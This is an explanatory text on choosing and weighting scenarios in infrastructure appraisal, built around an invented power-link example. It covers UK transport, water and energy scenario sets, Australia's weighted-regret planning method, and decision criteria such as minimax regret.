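The link's backers have written four scenarios and could generate thousands more by computer, but no board or regulator will read thousands of results. The backers need a small set that still covers the futures that matter. Others, including the regulator, the link's future customers and the promoters of rival projects, also have to accept the set as a fair test.

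### How many scenarios to use

Official guidance differs on how many scenarios to use. Rohr and Batley found that Infrastructure Australia calls for at least one alternative to the base case, while Dutch guidelines and the European Investment Bank call for two. The bank's two are a pessimistic scenario, based on what went wrong in earlier projects, and a "switching scenario", in which conditions are just bad enough for the project to miss its required return. Nellthorp and colleagues, in a white paper for Transport for Greater Manchester, advise planners to sketch seven to nine futures and develop two to four of them in detail. Federal rules in the United States require planners of long-distance power lines to use at least three scenarios.

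The number of scenarios varies much more widely in research. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found that water studies usually use about three to nine scenarios when people write them as coherent stories, and about 100 to 15,000 when a computer generates them.

The main practical limit is the number of model runs. Each scenario needs one run for the do-minimum and one for every option, and British transport appraisals repeat these for the opening year and a later year. Three options in 12 scenarios therefore require 96 runs. If each takes ten hours, that is 40 days of computing, plus the time needed to check and explain the results.

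### Diversity, plausibility and relevance

The UK's National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the government on long-term needs, ran into this limit when it forecast demand for transport and other services. Rohr and Batley report that Ives and colleagues (2017) began with three versions of economic growth, four of population, three of climate and two of the speed of technological change. These make 72 combinations, too many to model.

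Ives and colleagues reduced the possible scenarios to 12, which had to be diverse enough to test robustness, plausible and consistent, and relevant to the commission's objectives. They removed very extreme and very central combinations. They treated none of the 12 as more likely than the others, whereas Australia's electricity planners weight theirs.

Removing the central combinations makes sense because they add little to a test of robustness, but removing the extremes is harder to defend. If the link's backers had followed this rule, they might have dropped the early closure scenario. The rule is better suited to a commission that wants a broad picture of national demand than to an investor who wants to know what could ruin one project.

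The choice of model also mattered a good deal. The commission's model projected that road traffic would grow by 30% to 45% over 25 years, depending on the scenario. The government's own models, run in some of the same scenarios, projected 21% to 34%, so the two ranges barely overlap. The ranges for rail journeys were closer, at 11% to 27% in the commission's model and 11% to 33% in the government's. Ives and colleagues could only suggest reasons for the difference, such as self-driving cars, which the government's models left out. Planners who add more scenarios but use only one model may miss much of the uncertainty.

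The commission later concluded that a wide range of fairly simple scenarios was more useful than detailed modelling of a few. It argued that errors build up in complex models when uncertainty is high, though Rohr and Batley note that it cited no specific evidence for this.

In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg developed a mathematical measure of how diverse a set of scenarios is. They applied it to a well-known set of storylines about future greenhouse gas emissions and found that the storylines could have been more diverse. Carlsen and Talebian rated the scenario sets they assessed as fairly good. They also pointed out that a larger set can cover more possible futures but may also include scenarios that are nearly the same.

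Near-copies of a scenario waste time and also distort unweighted averages of the results, because each near-copy doubles the influence of one future. The table shows this for the link's original 2 TWh cable and the smaller 1.6 TWh cable from the computer search. If the smelter closes after year 15, the smaller cable loses £225m and the original loses £282m.

| Scenarios in the set | Average NPV, 2 TWh cable | Average NPV, 1.6 TWh cable |
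|---|---|---|
| Steady growth and early closure | −£60m | −£48m |
| Steady growth, a near-copy of it and early closure | £13m | £11m |

The near-copy scenario adds no new information, but it changes both averages from a loss to a gain and makes the larger cable look better than the smaller one. A promoter could add such a scenario deliberately, but planners who are comfortable with business as usual could easily add one by accident.

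Computers can help select scenarios. The method in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2021) filters a huge number of combinations down to a few that are plausible and differ from one another. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) also aimed to include futures that expose the weaknesses of the proposed plans. They tested this on infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding the criteria one at a time to see how each changed the selection.

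Both aims are useful for the link. The early closure and local generation scenarios reveal its weaknesses, but a set containing only such scenarios would not show that a small cable might lack capacity in an industrial boom.

### Whether the choice of scenarios changes the ranking of options

If the same option ranked first under every reasonable set of scenarios, the parties wouldn't need to argue much about which set to use. McPhail and colleagues tested whether this happens in a standard hypothetical problem, in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Cutting pollution protects the lake but costs money, and the lake deteriorates sharply once pollution passes a threshold. Five inputs are uncertain, including how fast the lake removes phosphorus naturally.

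One study compared 4,611 pollution plans across 300 sets of scenarios, each containing 20 to 100 scenarios. Some sets clustered around four very different futures, some ran in a line from the worst future to the best, and others spread evenly across all the combinations. The study scored every plan on eleven measures of robustness, such as its average or worst result.

The scores depended heavily on the set, often differing by more than 10%, but the rankings usually didn't. To compare two rankings, the researchers looked at every pair of plans and checked whether both sets of scenarios put the same plan ahead. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ are in the opposite order and there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

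$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In most comparisons the rankings were moderately or very similar, and the number of scenarios made little difference. The main exceptions were measures based on the shape of the distribution of results, such as skewness. Rankings by best-case reliability were also unstable, because almost every plan was fully reliable in at least one future, so most plans tied.

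An earlier experiment on airport planning by Kwakkel and colleagues, which McPhail and colleagues describe, is less reassuring. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. One likely explanation is that the sets in the lake study differed only in how they covered the same ranges for the five inputs, while the airport study changed the range itself. So the parties probably need to take more care over how wide the range is than over exactly where the scenarios fall within it.

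The lake study also used at least 20 scenarios throughout. Each scenario has far more influence in a set of four, as the near-copy of the steady growth scenario showed.

The choice of scenarios can affect which options are designed as well as how they rank. In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, optimising reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin produced importantly different designs under different groups of climate scenarios. McPhail and colleagues ranked a fixed list of plans, so their study couldn't detect this effect. If analysts choose scenarios after designing the options, they may rank those options fairly but miss a better one.

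### Should planners keep a core scenario?

Most appraisals compare other futures with a core scenario. In British transport appraisal, the core scenario combines central forecasts of population and the economy with policies that the government has funded and firmly adopted.

Supporters of the core scenario, whose case Rohr and Batley summarise, say that it gives everyone a reference point. A minister choosing between 50 schemes can't easily compare 50 ranges, and analysts need a baseline to show how far another future departs from current trends. The core scenario can serve both purposes without being a good forecast.

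Critics reply that people will treat the core scenario as a forecast anyway. The word "core" suggests that this future is the most likely, even when there is no evidence for that, and makes the other scenarios seem unimportant. A decision paper that gave the link's NPV as "£161m, with some downside scenarios" would have this effect.

The core scenario can also limit which options get designed. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) found more robust strategies and a greater variety of trade-offs between objectives when they searched for strategies in several chosen scenarios rather than in one reference scenario. An engineer who sizes a cable for the core scenario and only then tests it in others may never consider the cable that would have done best overall.

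Rohr and Batley report that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to keep its central forecast but give it less emphasis and publish alternative scenarios beside it. The Bank revises its forecasts every few months, but an investor can't change a cable that often once it is built. For infrastructure, the evidence supports using the core scenario to compare projects, but not to design them or to prove on its own that they are worthwhile.

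The British government intends to keep a common set of scenarios. The Department for Transport's *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025) states that officials will continue to publish a core scenario, probably defined as it is now, and guidance on some form of high and low scenarios.

### What a common set gains and loses

So far the backers have been free to choose their own scenarios. A regulator or ministry can instead require several parties or projects to use the same fixed group of scenarios, called a common scenario set.

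The main benefit of a common set of scenarios is comparability between projects. If one link passes in a mild recession and another fails in a severe one, the difference may come from the recessions rather than the links. A common set also makes it harder for promoters to leave out the futures in which their project fails. It saves work too. Rohr and Batley describe two Norwegian studies that recommended a common set so that municipalities wouldn't each have to create their own.

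But a common set may miss what matters most to a particular project. National planners would have no reason to write a scenario about one smelter, although its closure would cause the link's largest loss.

A common set of scenarios also leaves every project untested against the same risks. Suppose a government approves ten links after testing them all in the same four futures, none of which includes a decline in heavy industry. If heavy industry then declines, all ten may fail together. If the ten promoters had written their own scenarios, some would probably have considered such a decline. Their mistakes would have varied more, which would have made them less dangerous to the country.

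Three British sets show how planners have dealt with these problems in practice.

### The Department for Transport's seven scenarios

The department's Common Analytical Scenarios were seven ready-made futures for testing any kind of transport scheme. They covered a strong economy, a weak economy, a shift of growth between regions, changed travel habits, new technology and two routes to lower emissions. A databook gave the figures for each, so that a road scheme in Cornwall and a railway in Yorkshire could use the same assumptions. Rohr and Batley found no other country with similar scenarios for transport appraisal.

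On 11 December 2025 the Department for Transport issued the set for what it said was the last time in that format. It said this was partly because users had reported that the scenarios did not work for everyone and that the 2022 edition was out of date, given newer inputs such as official economic forecasts. The department also wanted schemes to use more relevant scenarios of their own, and to cover neglected subjects such as walking and cycling, freight and new forms of transport.

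Rohr and Batley raise two more problems. The department had found a common set of scenarios slow and expensive to produce, and some of the seven scenarios changed only one factor, which made them closer to sensitivity tests.

The department could have resolved the complaint about old figures by updating them, as it did for the final issue. The lack of relevance is harder to fix because it comes from using the same scenarios for different projects. The promoters of a freight terminal learn little from a scenario about how often people commute, however recent its figures are.

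The replacement will take several years to develop. Rohr and Batley describe it as a more flexible, modular framework that lets projects use bespoke scenarios where helpful. The department will also consider how to keep the benefits of the old set for those who liked it.

This plan brings back the risk that promoters will choose favourable futures. The department's existing rules on bespoke scenarios, such as the minimum spread in traffic growth, reduce that risk but don't remove it. A promoter could meet the minimum with a scenario about fuel prices that doesn't test the scheme's real weakness, such as its dependence on one large employer. Catching that omission would depend on a reviewer who knows the area.

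It is also hard to say how well the seven scenarios worked while they were in use. Rohr and Batley found very little published work that applied them, and they recommend a formal evaluation. Without one, the department may repeat old mistakes or discard something useful.

### Ofwat's eight reference scenarios

Ofwat, which regulates the prices of water companies in England and Wales, introduced eight common reference scenarios for its 2024 price review. It asked each company to place its five-year business plan within a long-term strategy and to test that strategy in all eight. There is a high and a low scenario for each of four factors: climate change, technology, demand for water and environmental ambition.

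Ofwat consulted on its ideas for the scenarios in May 2021, held three workshops with companies, other regulators and interested groups that autumn and winter, and published its final guidance in April 2022. Companies could then submit up to five questions each. In early 2023 Ofwat met each company to discuss its strategy, and that April it published the points that companies still needed to address. The process was long, at about two years, but companies had a chance to object before the scenarios affected their money.

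The simple structure makes it easy to see why an investment is needed. If a company needs a new reservoir only in the high-demand scenario, demand is the reason. This helps companies separate the investments in their core pathway, which they should make early, from those that can wait.

Used separately, though, the eight scenarios have the same weakness as changing one input at a time, because they never combine two factors. Suppose a company has 20 million litres a day to spare, severe climate change would cut its supply by 15 million litres a day, and high demand would require another 15 million. The company would have 5 million litres a day left under either scenario alone, but would be 10 million short if both happened together. Hot, dry weather tends to raise demand just as it reduces supply, so the combination is worth testing too.

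The eight scenarios therefore work best as a shared minimum. They let the regulator compare companies, but each company still needs to combine the factors and add local threats.

### Britain's Future Energy Scenarios

In 2020 Ofgem relied on four Future Energy Scenarios that the network company National Grid had developed. Dent and colleagues criticised this because the industry seemed to be using the same four for almost every decision, whether it looked three years ahead or forty. They thought four might be enough for buying generating capacity a few years ahead, where the main question is how much to buy, but quite inadequate for networks that last 40 years or more.

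Their other objection was that National Grid needed the scenarios for its own planning, and they were not designed mainly for regulation. Dent and colleagues pointed out, without accusing the company of bias, that its scenarios might leave out uncertainties that matter to consumers or society but not to a network company.

They proposed two groups of scenarios. The first would cover the likely views of the future, and analysts would study it in detail to find a few good options. The second would contain less likely developments, especially things that could go wrong, such as the loss of nuclear power or of energy imports. Analysts would study these in much less detail and use them to test the options from the first group. The report calls the first group "core scenarios", although none of its several futures is a central case.

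This is a sensible way to consider more futures without a huge increase in work. For the link, the backers might model steady growth and local generation hour by hour, but spend only an afternoon discussing a war that cuts the cable. However, rough treatment may become an excuse to ignore the extremes. A planner who has precise losses for two futures and only a paragraph about a third will probably give the third too little attention. An extreme scenario that could change the decision should move into the detailed group.

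Dent and colleagues also wanted every scenario in the first group to meet Britain's legally binding carbon targets, which two of the four existing scenarios did not. They argued that planners would otherwise design a compromise between obeying the law and breaking it. But a government can miss its own targets, and the chance of that may not be small. If planners study only successful policies in detail, they may approve lines to wind farms that nobody builds. The second group can include such a failure, but a scenario like this needs proper figures.

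The National Energy System Operator, a public body, took over the scenarios in October 2024. Its 2025 edition has three pathways that reach net zero emissions by 2050 and a fourth, called Falling Behind, that does not. Public ownership and a set of scenarios that mostly meet the targets are both close to what Dent and colleagues recommended. But there are still only four scenarios, and the first three describe routes to a goal, so they are more useful for planning a transition than for testing whether a line would still be worth building if the transition stalled.

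### Who should own the set, and how often to revise it

The choice of scenarios can settle a decision before the analysis starts, so it matters who chooses them. Dent and colleagues argue that decision makers should own the scenarios and help to define them, because otherwise analysts remote from the decision choose the futures that determine its outcome. They leave open whether Ofgem, a ministry or another part of government should be in charge.

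None of the possible owners of the common scenarios is neutral. A promoter knows the project best but wants it approved. A ministry may not want to publish a scenario in which its own policy fails. A regulator is less affected by either interest but may lack the staff, as Ofgem did in 2020. It therefore makes sense for a public body to own the common scenarios and consult on them, as Ofwat did, while promoters add scenarios specific to their projects and an independent reviewer checks what they left out.

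For the link, the regulator would set the assumptions for national demand and fuel prices. The backers would add the smelter's closure, and the reviewer would ask why the smelter closes after year 15 and not year 8.

Revising the set too rarely leaves planners with old figures, as transport planners found three years after the 2022 edition, but revising it too often makes projects hard to compare, because an unchanged project may pass one year's test and fail the next. New evidence can shift the ends of the range as well as the middle. In IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer on the latest common emissions scenarios for climate research, the highest emissions path is lower than in the previous set and, by a preliminary estimate, the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. A planner still using the old set would be testing against a high path that researchers have moved away from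 and a low path that is now too optimistic.

One solution is to revise the figures and the stories on different schedules. Planners can update population and price forecasts every year or two without changing what each scenario is about. They can review the scenarios before each major round of decisions, such as the five-yearly review of water prices, or sooner if events fall outside the range the scenarios cover. When the set changes, they should rerun the analysis for any unfunded project that only narrowly passed or failed.

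### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the assumptions

All three British sets require people to agree on assumptions before testing anything. In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) call this an "agree-on-assumptions" process and think the order should be reversed when uncertainty is deep. They worry that each side will argue for the assumptions that suit it, a concern the RAND study also raises.

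Their example is a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest category of hurricane, which would cost about $20bn to build and run. The table gives the system's estimated benefits at the two discount rates that US rules require.

| Assumptions | Benefit at a 7% discount rate | Benefit at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Such a storm comes once in 500 years and causes losses of $25bn | $1.3bn | $6bn |
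| The same losses, but storms become five times as likely over the century | $2.4bn | $23bn |
| More frequent storms and higher estimated losses | $4.8bn | $46bn |

The system is worth its cost in only two of the six cases. Kalra and colleagues add that side effects could halve or double the benefits, for example if people feel safer and build more houses behind the defences. The range then runs from $0.6bn to $92bn. More research might narrow the estimate of storm frequency, but it can't settle the discount rate, which is partly an ethical choice.

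In an "agree-on-decisions" process, the parties postpone that argument. They test each option under everyone's assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and only then discuss whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. Robust Decision Making, which uses a computer search, is one such method. The parties can still measure success by NPV, because the process changes only the order of the work. They can also keep separate scores for money, lives and the environment, so they don't have to agree on the value of a life before they start.

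In a small example, four experts advise a government on floods and irrigation in a forested valley. One expects the climate to resemble the past, one expects more rain and two expect less, and they also disagree about demand for timber. The government tests three plans in all four futures instead of choosing between the experts. The first plan is the best if the climate resembles the past but the worst if rainfall increases. The other two do reasonably well in nearly every future, so the experts can agree to reject the first plan while still disagreeing about the rain.

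The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, used the approach on a real plan. Projections from 21 climate models ranged from a 19% fall in winter rain and snow to an 8% rise. Analysts tested the agency's existing plan against 200 futures. Costs were unacceptably high in 120 of them, mainly when the climate was drier, less water was available from other regions and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency suggested eight additions and eventually chose a flexible version of the plan, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water in the near term, which reduced the number of high-cost futures to 25. Kalra and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported this version.

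On the Great Lakes, a board with American and Canadian members used a similar process to choose new rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. Shipping, hydropower, boating and environmental groups first said which lake levels they couldn't accept. Before looking at any climate forecasts, analysts worked out which changes in climate would cause those levels under each proposed rule. They then estimated how plausible those changes were, and board members could rely on whichever sources they trusted, such as climate models or historical records. Two rules did best over a wide range of climates, but even they failed in some quite plausible climates, so the board also recommended a programme for adjusting the rules later.

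These cases are encouraging, but several of the paper's authors helped to develop the methods, and they chose which cases to describe. Both cases also involved one body choosing between versions of its own plan. A ministry that can fund five of 50 projects has to compare projects that different teams have analysed, so it still needs some common assumptions.

The process still requires some early agreement. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that analyses that assign no likelihoods make implicit assumptions about the inputs' ranges. Someone must also decide what counts as failure. If the California agency had set a higher limit for acceptable costs, fewer than 120 futures would have failed. A party that wants a plan to pass can argue for narrower ranges or a higher limit, much as it would have argued for favourable forecasts.

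People can agree more easily that a scenario is worth testing than that it is likely. Whoever manages the common set can therefore let any party add a plausible scenario without asking the others to agree that it is likely. A smelter's owner, for example, could then accept a test of early closure without conceding that the smelter is in trouble.

The approach works best when some option does well under everyone's assumptions. If the smelter's owner expects it to stay open and the regulator doubts it, choosing either cable would not settle the disagreement, because both cables lose heavily if the smelter closes early. The two sides would still have to argue about how likely closure is, or look for a third design that loses less.

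## Judging robustness across scenarios

The link's backers calculate the NPV of several designs in each of the four scenarios. The large link is the original 2 TWh design. The small link is cheaper than the 1.6 TWh cable from the computer search and loses much less if the smelter closes. The expandable link starts small but leaves room for more capacity later. The table gives invented NPVs for these designs in millions of pounds.

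| Option | Steady growth | Industrial boom | Early closure | Local generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large link | 161 | 600 | −282 | −100 |
| Small link | 120 | 200 | −60 | 40 |
| Expandable link | 130 | 480 | −110 | 0 |
| No link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building no link is worth zero in every scenario because the backers measure benefits against the do-minimum. The large link does best under steady growth and in a boom, the small link does best with more local generation, and building no link is best if the smelter closes early. The expandable link isn't the best option in any scenario.

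To compare the options, the backers need a robustness criterion, a rule that turns each row of the table into a single score. Decision theorists have proposed several, and they lead to different choices.

### Scoring the options

Let $V_{as}$ be the NPV of option $a$ in scenario $s$. Abraham Wald's worst-case criterion ranks each option by its lowest NPV:

$$\max_a \min_s V_{as}$$

All three links lose money if the smelter closes early, so the backers would build none of them. They would also reject almost any other project, because nearly every investment loses money in some plausible future.

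Leonard Savage's criterion, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available in the same scenario. Regret is the gap between them, and the backers choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$R_{as} = \max_b V_{bs} - V_{as}, \qquad \min_a \max_s R_{as}$$

| Option | Steady growth | Industrial boom | Early closure | Local generation | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
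| Large link | 0 | 0 | 282 | 140 | 282 |
| Small link | 41 | 400 | 60 | 0 | 400 |
| Expandable link | 31 | 120 | 110 | 40 | 120 |
| No link | 161 | 600 | 0 | 40 | 600 |

The expandable link now ranks first. Building nothing ranks last, because it would forgo £600m in a boom.

The equal-weight criterion, which decision theorists credit to Laplace, is the plain average over the $n$ scenarios:

$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_s V_{as}$$

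The expandable link has the highest average here too, at £125m. But the backers may think some scenarios deserve more weight than others. If they give steady growth a weight of 0.5, the boom 0.3 and the other two 0.1 each, the large link has the highest average, at £222m.

Leonid Hurwicz's criterion combines only the best and worst results of each option. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist:

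$$\max_a \left[\alpha \max_s V_{as} + (1-\alpha)\min_s V_{as}\right]$$

The expandable link ranks first if $\alpha$ is between about 0.19 and 0.59. A more pessimistic backer would build nothing, and a more optimistic one would build the large link. The small link never ranks first, partly because the formula leaves out the local generation scenario, in which it is the only option that makes money.

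A threshold criterion counts the scenarios in which an option reaches a minimum result $T$:

$$\max_a \#\{s : V_{as} \ge T\}$$

With an NPV threshold of £25m, the small link passes in three scenarios and the other links in two. But at £50m the three links tie, and at £150m the large link ranks first. If the backers require only an NPV of at least zero, building nothing passes in all four scenarios. With any threshold above zero, a loss of £282m and breaking even both count as failures, with no difference between them.

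| Criterion | Large link | Small link | Expandable link | No link | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst NPV | −282 | −60 | −110 | 0 | No link |
| Maximum regret | 282 | 400 | 120 | 600 | Expandable |
| Average, equal weights | 94.75 | 75 | 125 | 0 | Expandable |
| Best and worst, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 159 | 70 | 185 | 0 | Expandable |
| Scenarios at £25m or more | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Small |
| Average, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 222.3 | 118 | 198 | 0 | Large |

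Every option in the table comes first under at least one criterion, so calling a link "robust" means little unless its backers say which criterion they used. Dent and colleagues regard simple rules like Hurwicz's as naive, and note that planners have seldom used any of the classic rules except equal weights and minimax regret. Minimax regret has caused the most argument.

### Why planners use regret

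Many planners know minimax regret as "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, list proposals to use it for siting facilities, managing waste and building flood defences. They criticise the rule but also explain its appeal.

The regret criterion's main technical advantage is that it focuses on scenarios where the decision makes a difference. Suppose the backers compared the total cost of supplying the receiving region instead of NPVs. Without a link, supply might cost £14bn over 40 years in a boom and at most £11bn in any other scenario. If the boom were the most expensive scenario for every option, the large link would be the best option under the worst-case criterion because it saves the most in a boom, whereas with NPVs the best option under the same criterion was to build nothing. The regrets are the same in both versions,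 because costs that no link can change cancel out when the backers compare two options in the same scenario.

Anderson and Zachary also tested the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by the worst case gave an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by regret gave 0.329. The lowest possible average is 0.325, which a planner would get by always choosing the option with the lowest average cost. The regret rule came close to this without using the probabilities, at least in problems this simple.

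The other attraction is that a fixed rule that needs no probabilities helps protect public officials from accusations of favouritism when their choice between projects can be worth a great deal to the firms involved. Regret also resembles the way auditors and voters judge a decision afterwards, by asking how much better the alternatives would have been.

### The case against least worst regret

In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) proved that two extreme scenarios alone often determine the result of the analysis. The proof applies to decisions about a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, when the cost curve in each scenario is convex, meaning it bends upwards on both sides of its lowest point.

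Buying more capacity reduces regret if demand turns out to be high, but increases it if demand turns out to be low, because more of the capacity is wasted. If regret is plotted against capacity for each scenario, the maximum regret is smallest where the highest falling curve crosses the highest rising one. Every other scenario's curve passes below that crossing or through it, so the planner could change or delete those scenarios without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than the two whose curves cross there. Anderson and Zachary extended the result to decisions about $n$ quantities, where at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer.

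Zachary's main example was Britain's purchase of generating capacity for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid, which then ran the electricity system, considered 19 scenarios and variants. The cost of buying capacity $x$ in scenario $i$ was

$$f_i(x) = 17{,}000\,E_i(x) + 49{,}000\,x$$

Here $x$ is in megawatts and $E_i(x)$ is the demand, in megawatt-hours, that the system would fail to meet. The company valued each missing megawatt-hour at £17,000 and put the yearly cost of each megawatt of capacity at £49,000. Because shortages become rarer roughly exponentially as capacity increases, Zachary could approximate the cost as $b_i e^{-\lambda x} + cx$, where $b_i$ measures how severe the shortages are in scenario $i$, $\lambda$ how fast they shrink with extra capacity, and $c$ the cost of capacity. The capacity with the smallest maximum regret is then

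$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\lambda\,(b_{\max} - b_{\min})}{c\,(\log b_{\max} - \log b_{\min})}$$

Only the largest and smallest values of $b$ appear in the formula. In the full calculation, a low-demand variant of one main scenario and a cold-weather variant of another determined the result. Their regret curves crossed at 47.8 GW, and the other 17 scenarios had no effect. Zachary advised taking great care in defining the extreme scenarios, since planners may treat them as minor variants.

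Yet the rule did little harm in this case. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability would have led to almost the same figure, 48.0 GW. Zachary attributes this to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced and having regret curves of nearly the same shape.

The power link has neither advantage. The maximum regrets for its options all come from the boom and early closure scenarios, so the backers could drop steady growth and local generation without changing the scores. If they left out the boom instead, the small link would rank first, with a maximum regret of £60m against £110m for the expandable link. Their choice of link therefore depends on whether they consider the boom plausible enough to include.

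Ranking options by maximum regret can also change the choice between existing options when an option that would be rejected is added. Suppose a planner also considers a giant link, with invented NPVs of £100m, £900m, −£600m and −£300m in the four scenarios. The best result in a boom rises from £600m to £900m. This raises the expandable link's maximum regret from £120m to £420m, but the large link's only from £282m to £300m. The large link now ranks first, even though the giant link has a maximum regret of £600m and would not be built.

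Anderson and Zachary warn that this weakness allows firms to game a competition between projects. The large link's promoter could submit the giant link purely to improve the large link's ranking. But a new option can affect the others' regrets only if it beats all of them in at least one scenario. A regulator could therefore require that any project with the best result in a scenario be one its promoter could really build.

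Dent and colleagues, who include Zachary, advised Ofgem against relying on regret for long-term decisions, mainly because it takes no account of how likely the scenarios are. In the link's table, the early closure scenario would affect the regrets equally whether everyone thought its chance was 1% or 40%. Planners usually have some view of these likelihoods, and Dent and colleagues suspect that it affects the analysis anyway through the choice of scenarios, where it is harder to see.

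They also worry that the people who carry out the plan may forget risks that appear in the full set of scenarios but not in the few that determined the decision. If the backers chose the expandable link because of the boom and closure scenarios, they might pay too little attention to new wind farms.

They also warn that some analysts wrongly assume the list of options should contain only those that are optimal in some scenario. National Grid did something similar by considering only 19 levels of capacity, each of which just met the reliability standard in one scenario, and so recommended 47.9 GW. The difference was trivial there, but the same restriction would have removed the expandable link from the backers' table before they calculated any regrets.

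Finally, regret counts £100m the same in every scenario. After the smelter has closed, the region might be poorer, and cheap electricity might matter more to its residents. This objection is sound, but it applies equally to averages and the worst-case criterion, so it is a reason to examine the values in each scenario rather than to choose a different rule.

Planners can meet the objection about likelihood by giving the regrets weights, as Australia's do.

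### How Australia weights scenarios and regrets

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes an Integrated System Plan for the eastern Australian grid every two years. The plan compares "candidate development paths", each a set of transmission projects with dates. In every scenario, AEMO calculates how much each path would save compared with building only the transmission projects already under way.

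According to AEMO's *ISP Methodology* (2025), the operator must rank the paths by their weighted average benefit, after removing any path without a positive benefit in the most likely scenario. AER's *Review report* (2026), from the Australian Energy Regulator, explains that the regulator's guidelines also call for a balance between the risks of building too much and too little. AEMO may therefore use a second ranking, least-worst weighted regret, which multiplies each regret by the scenario's probability $p_s$ before finding the largest:

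$$\min_a \max_s \; p_s R_{as}$$

The methodology illustrates this with seven made-up paths. The table shows the two that matter most, in millions of Australian dollars.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Scenario D | Weighted average | Worst weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 40% | 25% | 25% | 10% | | |
| Best of the seven paths | 144 | 368 | 167 | 201 | | |
| Path 4 | 136 | 368 | 131 | 193 | 198 | 9 |
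| Path 7 | 126 | 351 | 141 | 194 | 193 | 7 |

Path 4 has the highest average, but its worst weighted regret is A$9m, in scenario C, where it would build too much. Path 7 has a slightly lower average but reduces that regret. Comparing the two is useful because it shows how much of the average is given up for the lower regret. AEMO may choose a path like Path 7 if it explains the choice fully and can show that the choice reflects how much risk consumers want to take. It consults a consumer panel on this.

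Weighting the regrets addresses the complaint that the rule ignores likelihood, but it makes the ranking depend on how the scenarios are divided. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the large power link has a worst weighted regret of £28m and the expandable link £36m, so the large link ranks first. If the backers split the boom into two almost identical booms with a weight of 0.15 each, the expandable link's worst weighted regret falls to £18m and it moves into first place, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Splitting a scenario this way doesn't affect the weighted average, so planners should be suspicious if only the regret ranking changes.

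AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) uses three weighted scenarios. Step Change (46%) has strong growth in household solar panels and batteries. In Slower Growth (27%), the economy is weaker and some large industrial users close. In Accelerated Transition (27%), the economy and clean technology advance faster. AEMO (2025) announced these weights about a month before it published the draft plan.

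To set them, AEMO held a full-day workshop with 25 energy sector representatives in September 2025. They discussed 18 parameters and voted anonymously on how likely each was, as described in AEMO's *2025-26 Inputs, Assumptions and Scenarios*. AEMO then combined the votes according to each parameter's importance to the scenarios.

For earlier plans, panels judged each scenario as a whole, and they often disagreed. AEMO's *2024 ISP Delphi Panel overview* reports that 18 of 33 panel members gave the Green Energy Exports scenario a chance of less than 15%. Six members rated Progressive Change that low, and two rated Step Change that low. AEMO has since replaced Green Energy Exports, after further consultation confirmed that the scenario's hydrogen assumptions were too optimistic. Asking panels how likely each scenario is can therefore help planners improve the scenarios as well as weight them.

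Judging one parameter at a time is easier for experts, but it makes the resulting percentages harder to interpret. If 18 independent parameters each had a 90% chance of turning out as a scenario describes, the chance that all of them did would be only 15%. The 46% for Step Change is therefore better understood as its importance relative to the other two scenarios than as the chance that it will come true.

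All three scenarios also assume that governments meet their energy and emissions targets. AEMO has to include the officially listed targets and doesn't assess whether they are feasible. In July 2026 the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, rejected a proposal to require AEMO to judge how likely governments were to meet them. AEMC's *Treatment of policies and costs in the ISP* (2026) argues that any such judgement would be contested. That is probably true, but leaving it out gives zero weight to futures in which governments miss a target.

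In 2026, AEMO chose the least-cost path of the 34 on its shortlist and didn't need to give up average benefit to lower regret. The path's new transmission was worth A$28bn in net benefits, averaged over the three scenarios. AEMO found that the choice also held up under delays in building generation and transmission.

### Minimax regret across climate models

Aversion to regret didn't affect the choice of path in Australia, but it made a large difference in a recent study of climate policy. Economists use integrated assessment models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, but they disagree about how warming affects the economy and how population and output will grow. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published components into 100 models. They found the best emissions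 policy for each model and tested every policy in all 100.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax regret policy, eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy designed to give the best average result, treating all the models as equally likely, does so nearly 30 years later. Peak warming under the minimax regret policy ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C, depending on which model is right. Across all the policies, it reaches as much as 5°C.

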